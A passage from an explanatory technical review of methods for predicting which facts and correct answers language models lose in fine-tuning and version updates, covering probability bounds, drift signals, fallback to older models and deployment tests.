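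Subtracting $R$ from the distance gives $a' = a - R$. If $a'$ is positive, an inequality that David Freedman published in 1975 gives

$$P(\text{the margin crosses the boundary}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{a'^2}{2(V + c\,a'/3)}\right)$$

The distance is squared, so the bound falls quickly as the distance grows. The term with $c$ accounts for the possibility that a few large steps move the margin as far as many small ones.

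An invented fact with $a = 1$, $V = 0.03$, $c = 0.05$ and $R = 0.4$ has $a' = 0.6$. The exponent is then −0.36/(2 × 0.04) = −4.5, which gives a bound of 0.011. Su and Zhang certify a fact when its bound is below 0.05.

| Coefficient change $R$ | Remaining distance $a'$ | Bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.011 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 | No |

The 55% in the last row is an upper bound on the chance that the model forgets the fact. The true chance could be close to zero, but the method can't show that.

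Each bound covers one fact, so a developer has to add the bounds to cover several facts together. With ten facts bounded at 0.011 each, the chance of forgetting at least one could be as high as 11%.

A second bound, based on Azuma's inequality, doesn't need a variance estimate because it assumes that all $T$ steps could be as large as $c$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{a'^2}{2Tc^2}\right)$$

With $R = 0$ and 40 steps, the Azuma bound gives 0.0067 for the invented fact, about 300 times the Freedman value. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains that Freedman's inequality is tighter when the actual variance is far below the worst case. Su and Zhang tested the Azuma bound only with $R = 0$.

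### Results

They tested the bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, type of fact, learning rate and seed. In nearly every condition, they did 32 new training runs from the same starting weights. A bound fails on a fact if the model forgets that fact in significantly more of these runs than the bound allows. In the table, each certified fact in each run counts as one fact-run pair.

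| Rule | Eligible facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Fact-run pairs | Times forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman bound with $R$ set to zero | 81.0% | 14 | 118,928 | 344 |
| Complete Freedman bound | 23.8% | 0 | 34,256 | 0 |
| Azuma bound | 17.3% | 0 | 24,688 | 0 |
| Every fact with $R < a$ | 31.0% | 0 | 44,976 | 0 |

The models forgot eligible facts in about 2.9% of all pairs. The pairs selected by the complete bound included no losses, while a random selection of the same size would have included nearly 1,000. This comparison is better evidence than the absence of failures in individual conditions, because the test for those failures can miss large violations. With 32 runs, a fact with a bound of 0.05 counts as a failure only if the model forgets it at least eight times. The test has an 80% chance of detecting such a failure only if the true chance of forgetting is at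 least 30%.

Still, the 34,256 pairs are far from independent, because facts in the same run share an update and runs in the same condition share a starting point. Many conditions were also easy. In the last study, only 10 of the 24 conditions had both some forgetting and at least one fact certified by the complete bound.

The simplified bound, which sets $R$ to zero, failed on 34 facts, all with $R \ge a$. Ignoring the coefficient change doesn't fully explain these failures. Su and Zhang also tried a version that uses the right coefficients at each check and so doesn't need $R$, and it failed in five conditions, again only on facts with $R \ge a$. A large $R$ seems to indicate that the first-order model as a whole describes new runs badly.

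Even for the safer facts, where $R < a$, the actual spread of the final margins was typically 1.6 times the predicted spread, and doubling the variance allows for a factor of only about 1.4. The complete bound still held because the facts it certified were far from the boundary. For 99% of them, $a - R$ was more than three times the actual spread. The results therefore support using the method to select safe facts more than they support the exact probabilities it gives.

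The selection is also very cautious, since most facts with $R \ge a$ survived every run. The ratio $R/a$ helps rank these facts by risk, because the share forgotten at least once rises steadily with it, reaching 63% for facts with $R/a \ge 16$.

Measuring $R$ appears to add useful information beyond the margin. When Su and Zhang certified every fact with $a$ of at least 0.66, the rule covered about 12% of eligible facts, and the models forgot a certified fact in five of roughly 18,000 pairs. Requiring $R < a$ instead covered more than twice as many facts, and the models forgot none of them. However, $a$ alone ranked facts better by AUROC than the simplified bound in five of the six conditions where they compared the two.

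### The failed screen

Su and Zhang noticed the importance of $R$ only after seeing much of the data. They had first tried to save the simplified bound by screening whole conditions. For each condition, they took the median of $a/\sqrt{V}$ over the facts that the simplified bound certified. If the median was at least 30, they used the simplified bound for every fact in that condition, and otherwise they used the Azuma bound. In the earlier conditions, this procedure certified 64% of eligible facts without a failure.

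On new starting states, the screen failed in 5 of 31 conditions, one more than the preset limit. A median describes a typical fact and can hide a minority at much greater risk. In one Qwen3-0.6B condition, the median was 45, well above the threshold, but the simplified bound failed on 9 of the 31 facts it certified.

The threshold may also have fit the earlier data too closely, since a later check showed that 30 was the lowest value tried that removed every failure from those data. But even with the same model, facts and learning rate, the number of times Qwen3-0.6B forgot an eligible fact ranged from 0 to 233 across seeds. Rebuilding one condition with the same settings and type of processor produced different starting weights and a different outcome.

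After finding the pattern in $R$, they registered tests of it on 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts. All three had $R \ge a$, but that is too few to establish that failures occur only when $R \ge a$.

### Limits and cost

The mathematical guarantee applies to a linear surrogate, a simplified version of the margin that follows the first-order model. Nobody has proved a limit on how far the real margin can depart from the surrogate, so the evidence for real models comes from the test runs.

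Those tests cover only LoRA with plain SGD over 40 or 80 steps. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Under Adam, the probes' effects stopped being proportional to probe size after about ten steps.

The bound also covers only the uncertainty from reordering the same training examples. The reference run already reflects the overall effect of the new data, so changing that data requires a new reference run and new probes.

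A developer could instead repeat the update and count how often the model forgets each fact. If the model retains a fact in all of 59 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of forgetting it is below 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. The probes take as much computation as 38 runs when each run has 40 steps and 68 runs when each has 80, so they need less computation than the 59 repeated runs only in the shorter case. The computation for the probes grows with the square of the run's length. For a 1,000-step update, probing every ten steps would take as much computation as about 800 runs.

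Simulation also doesn't rely on a linear surrogate, works with Adam and can certify facts with $R \ge a$. The probes are more attractive for very small risks, because showing by simulation that a chance is below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 surviving runs, while the probes use the same compute whatever bound they give. Either method makes sense only if developers will run the same update many times, since training once and testing the result takes less compute for a single update.

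### Guarantees about averages

Other methods limit the average loss of old skills without estimating the risk to each fact. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that one training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the average loss on old tasks by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $L$ is the current loss on the new examples. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown, so the formula can't certify a fact, but it suggests taking smaller steps when the loss is high. When Qwen3-4B learned about invented authors, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on four general tests by 9.6 points. With the adjusted learning rate, the score rose by 0.1 points, and accuracy on the new material was almost the same.

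*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight within which average accuracy on an old task stays above a chosen level. After an update, the method moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. This works for any new data or training method, but individual answers can still flip as long as the average stays high enough. The calculation also becomes less precise in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to learn.

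## Testing the signals on real model updates

Su and Zhang could repeat one small update dozens of times, but someone who switches from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 gets a single new model, usually without access to its training data. Sheng and Lu tested how well various signals rank negative flips in this situation.

Sheng and Lu's main tests cover five updates within a model family: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treat a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger, with average accuracy 29 points higher. All the models came out between 2023 and 2025 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. None used a separate reasoning phase in the tests; Qwen3 has one, but they switched it off.

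Every model answered each item once, with greedy decoding. On the multiple-choice tests, it had to pick an option immediately. On the math tests, it wrote out a solution, and on the coding tests, it wrote a short program that had to pass automatic checks. The table gives the ranges over the five main updates.

| Test | Task | Correct old answers | Negative flips | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
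| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 826–1,245 | 217–365 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 126–147 | 38–61 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | Math | 559–1,196 | 31–132 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Math | 449–3,437 | 115–248 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Code | 43–125 | 10–17 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Code | 121–296 | 17–40 | 10–14% |

Mistral had the highest rate, losing 55% of its correct MATH answers in an update that raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the flips in the table are probably noise, as Cacioli found for one of the same updates.

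### Confidence before the update

Before an update, a developer can measure only the old model. Sheng and Lu ranked that model's correct answers from least to most confident and calculated how well the ranking predicted which ones would flip.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
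| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 to 3 (boundary case) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

In the main updates, the old model's low confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is not much better than guessing. On multiple choice, the old model's margin did about as well as its confidence, and combining the two hardly helped.

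The MMLU-Pro result is less impressive than it looks because many of the old models' correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Most of the questions have ten options, and the old models got only 28% to 42% of them right. Under the correction for guessing described earlier, luck would account for 30% to 73% of the flips, depending on the update. Models usually have low confidence in their guesses, and predicting that a lucky guess won't be repeated is easier than predicting which knowledge a model will lose. Sheng and Lu did not separate flips due to luck from flips due to lost knowledge.

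The boundary case contradicts the thin-margin hypothesis. Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.30 on MMLU-Pro, which means that its confident answers flipped more often than its doubtful ones. Its confidence may have reflected a bias toward certain answer letters more than knowledge, but nobody has tested this. The set of correct answers was also small.

A GSM8K problem illustrates why longer answers are harder to forecast. A dance teacher gives 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 counted 33 classes a week and got $7,425. Qwen3 counted only one class per weekday, for a total of 13, and got $2,925, though the rest of its arithmetic was correct. An average over all the tokens of Qwen2.5's solution is unlikely to predict that the next version will misread one phrase.

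### Measuring how far a model has moved

Once the new model exists, an operator can compare it directly with the old one. Sheng and Lu computed several drift signals, which measure how much the two models differ on the same text. For written answers, one model generates the text and then both score it token by token.

Likelihood drift is the difference between the two average log-probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens written by the new model, it is

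$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

If the average is −0.2 under the new model and −0.5 under the old one, the drift is 0.3, so each token is typically about 35% more probable under the new model. A second version of the signal uses the old model's answer instead.

Likelihood drift ignores every token that the model could have written but didn't. Token-level KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) includes the alternatives:

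$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $v$ at step $t$. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence at that step is 0.23. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Sheng and Lu included only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which cover nearly all of the probability.

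Representation drift compares the lists of numbers in the models' last layers, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$:

$$1 - \frac{h_{\text{old}}\cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\|h_{\text{old}}\|\,\|h_{\text{new}}\|}$$

The formula gives 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Both lists must have the same length, which was true for only three of the five main updates. Even when the lengths match, two models can store the same information in different positions, and the formula will then give a high value.

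There is some evidence that drift correlates with forgetting in general. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on new tasks with many settings. They measured drift as the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, and a curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in how much performance the models lost on older tests. In a small image experiment, a fitted curve explained 96%.

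*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on teaching models new facts, found this pattern on one dataset, where more divergence went with more forgetting, but often found the reverse on another. Each correlation used only six fine-tuned models, so the evidence is weak either way. Even a reliable correlation would help a developer estimate only how much a model will forget, not which answers are at risk.

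### What drift adds to confidence

A drift signal could have a good AUROC just because it is high whenever the new model is unsure. To rule this out, Sheng and Lu used an added-value test. They fitted a formula that predicts flips from the new model's confidence alone, then a second one that also includes the signal $s$:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \sigma\left(b_0 + b_1\,\text{conf}_{\text{new}} + b_2\,s\right)$$

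They fitted the coefficients on four-fifths of the old model's correct answers, calculated the AUROC on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing once. The signal's added value is the AUROC of the second formula minus that of the first.

Likelihood drift on the new model's answer is the new model's confidence minus the old model's average log-probability for the same text. The formula already contains the new model's confidence, so the only new information being tested is how probable the new answer is under the old model.

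| Test | New-model confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82–0.85 | Not applicable | |
| GPQA | 0.65–0.74 | Not applicable | |
| GSM8K | 0.62–0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH | 0.57–0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 4 of 5 |
| HumanEval | 0.42–0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP | 0.62–0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

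The new model's confidence was the strongest predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions. But it was only slightly better than the old model's confidence on MMLU-Pro, and no better for Llama 3. Most of the ranking could therefore be obtained from the old model's confidence before the update.

Likelihood drift and token-level KL helped most often on MATH and the two coding tests. The gains on MATH are the most believable, because each update had at least 115 flips, and three of the five gained between 0.055 and 0.079. The gains on HumanEval could easily be due to chance. Mistral had ten flips, so each test portion had two flips and about seven other answers, and reversing the order of one pair would change its AUROC by about 0.07. Sheng and Lu give no confidence intervals for the gains. They call a pattern recurring if at least three of the five updates improve, which would happen half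 the time if each result were a coin toss.

The best signal also varied by update. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, tested on MATH, likelihood drift slightly lowered the AUROC, while representation drift averaged over the whole answer raised it by 0.135, the largest gain on that test.

Combining all the drift signals rarely beat the best single one. The combination was better by more than 0.01 in only 4 of 30 cases and worse by more than 0.01 in 6. Sheng and Lu conclude that the signals compete with one another instead of adding different information. They may be right, but they chose the best single signal for each case after seeing the results, which biases the comparison toward single signals. A formula with many coefficients also fits badly when the data contain only a dozen flips.

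On MMLU-Pro, a measure of the distance between the two models' option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. This measure mainly detects that the answer has changed, and any change from a correct answer gives a wrong one, so Sheng and Lu report it separately from the predictors.

The same logic applies to math, though they did not test it there. If the old model's answer is correct, comparing its final number with the new model's would identify nearly every flip without any drift signal. Likelihood drift can still save computation, since the old model does less work to score a finished solution than to write its own. Drift may be more useful for code, where two different programs can both be correct.

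### When the old answer may be wrong

These results all depend on knowing which old answers were right, which nobody knows for live requests. Sheng and Lu therefore repeated the calculation over all items, and the AUROC of new-model confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63.

This happens because the comparison group changes. Among questions the old model got right, the new model also gets right every question that doesn't flip. Predicting flips then only requires separating the new model's errors from its correct answers, which confidence does fairly well. Across all questions, those that don't flip also include ones both models get wrong. The new model tends to be unsure about those too, so they rank as high as the flips.

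For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the published counts imply the following breakdown of the 3,000 questions:

| Old model | New model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong (negative flip) | 365 |
| Right | Right | 880 |
| Wrong | Right (positive flip) | about 428 |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 1,327 |

Half of the 2,635 questions that aren't negative flips are ones that both models got wrong. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each of the other three groups, weighted by their size. Confidence separated the flips from the 880 with an AUROC of 0.85. If it could not separate them at all from the 1,327, and had an AUROC of 0.60 against the positive flips, the result would be

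$$0.33 \times 0.85 + 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.16 \times 0.60 \approx 0.63$$

which matches the measured value. The 0.50 and 0.60 are assumptions, but they show that confidence doesn't have to get any worse at spotting the new model's errors for the score to collapse.

The drop should be small when the old model is rarely wrong. Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten GSM8K problems, and the AUROC there fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Some drift signals also dropped only slightly. On MBPP, in the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the AUROC for likelihood drift fell from 0.74 to 0.72, while the AUROC for confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

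These figures for single signals may be slightly too high, because Sheng and Lu seem to have decided after seeing the results whether a high or a low value of each signal should count as risky. None of the figures is below 0.5, and a ranking with an AUROC of 0.45 elsewhere in the paper is listed here as 0.55. In a sample as small as Mistral's on HumanEval, choosing the direction this way would by itself give a useless signal an average AUROC of about 0.58.

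### What a score is worth in use

A team cannot tell from an AUROC how many flips it will find. Suppose the old model has 1,000 correct answers, 60 of them will flip, and reviewers have time to check 100. If the 100 riskiest answers include 40% of the flips, the reviewers find 24 flips and check 76 answers that were fine. A random selection of 100 would include about six flips, so the signal is useful, but the reviewers still miss 36 flips, more than half of the total.

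This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79 if the risk scores of flips and non-flips follow bell curves with the same spread. The same AUROC gives very different results at other flip rates:

| Flips among 1,000 correct answers | Flips among the 100 reviewed | Share of flips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11 | 42% |
| 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 290 | 74 | 26% |

The first row uses the flip rate for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on GSM8K, and the last row's rate is close to those on MMLU-Pro. Reviewers spend most of their time on unchanged answers when flips are rare. When flips are common, about three in four checks find one, but the budget is too small to find most of the flips.

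### Falling back on the old model

An operator who still has the old model can use it to answer the riskiest requests. This repairs some negative flips but gives up some positive ones, so over $N$ requests accuracy changes by

$$\frac{\text{negative flips repaired} - \text{positive flips lost}}{N}$$

Sheng and Lu tried this on three combinations of update and test, sending 10% of the items back to the old model. The table compares two triggers for sending an item back, a drift signal and the new model's confidence. The last column gives the change in accuracy compared with always using the new model.

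| Update and test | Flips repaired, drift | Flips repaired, confidence | Accuracy change with drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | 18 of 45 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +1.8 |

Fallback produced a net gain in only one test, where it repaired five of 164 programs and lost two, for a net improvement of three. In the MBPP test, it lost as many correct answers as it gained. Sheng and Lu also acknowledge that they used a different drift signal in each row and chose the signals after seeing the results. The experiment shows that fallback is possible but gives little reason to expect it to help with the next update.

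Older work on smaller classifiers had better results by learning when to fall back. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, trained a small network, or gate, along with the new model. For each input it produces a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the final scores are

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{z_{\text{old}}}{\tau} + \alpha\,z_{\text{new}}$$

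where $\tau$ is a constant that keeps the old scores on a suitable scale. When the new model tends to be wrong on a kind of input, training pushes $\alpha$ down and the old model's scores count for more.

The gate cut negative flips by an average of 62% across two updates of BERT on three tasks, without lowering accuracy. In the update from the base to the large model, for example, flips on a paraphrase test fell from 4.1% to 1.2% of items. Averaging the two models' scores with one fixed weight per task cut flips by about half, so much of the benefit did not require knowing which inputs were risky. The method works because both models choose from the same short list of labels. Two written solutions can't be averaged, and keeping both models in service costs more than running one.

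Users may also care more about a lost answer than a gained one. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, give a rule for this. When the two models disagree, the operator accepts the new answer only if

$$\frac{P(\text{new answer right})}{P(\text{old answer right})} > \frac{c_{\text{neg}}}{c_{\text{pos}}}$$

where $c_{\text{neg}}$ is the cost of a negative flip and $c_{\text{pos}}$ the benefit of a positive one. Suppose an old model with 80% accuracy and a new one with 85% disagree on a yes/no question. If their errors are independent, the new model alone is right with probability 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, and the old model alone with probability 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. The new answer is therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be right. An operator who considers a lost answer three times as bad as a gained one is good should keep the old answer.

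Träuble and colleagues estimate these probabilities from each model's past accuracy, so they don't need labels for the new items. But they assume that errors are independent across model versions, and real versions share many of their mistakes.

Past accuracy must be measured with the same prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini on the same documents lowered exact agreement with human judges from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. The old model would be a sensible fallback only with the first prompt.

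### A sound test

Sheng and Lu fit their formula on about 80% of an update's flips and test it on the same update. A developer waiting for a new version does not have any of that version's flips. A more realistic test would use earlier updates to choose the signal, the direction that counts as risky and the cutoff, then apply them unchanged to a new update. Their data would allow a first attempt, with four updates for fitting and the fifth for testing.

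The right baseline depends on whether the forecast is due before or after the update. A signal available before the update should predict flips better than the old model's confidence does. If the update is a simple rerun or fine-tune, the signal should also do better than a prediction based on one extra retrained copy. A signal that needs the new model should do better than that model's confidence and, where answers are short enough to compare, better than checking whether the old and new models agree. The flip labels should come from repeated answers to each item, so that a signal gets no credit for predicting random variation in the answers.

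The report should then give the number of flips found within a stated review budget, the number missed and, for fallback, the number of correct answers lost. It should also give a confidence interval for the flip rate among the selected answers. If reviewers find 24 flips among 100 answers, the 95% interval is about 17% to 33%, so another signal that finds 20 isn't clearly worse.

Fixing the rules in advance is just as important when deciding whether to adopt a new model. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies write down what a model must do in each risky area, such as producing valid JSON every time, and block any update that falls short. They tried this on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Structured output changed more between versions than database and login code did. The trial was small, and they set the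 thresholds by intuition.

Such checks need only the model's replies, but most of Sheng and Lu's signals need token scores or internal values that commercial services don't provide. Xu and Wu found reliable regressions in OpenAI's reasoning models too, but no one has shown that any of these signals would have predicted those regressions.
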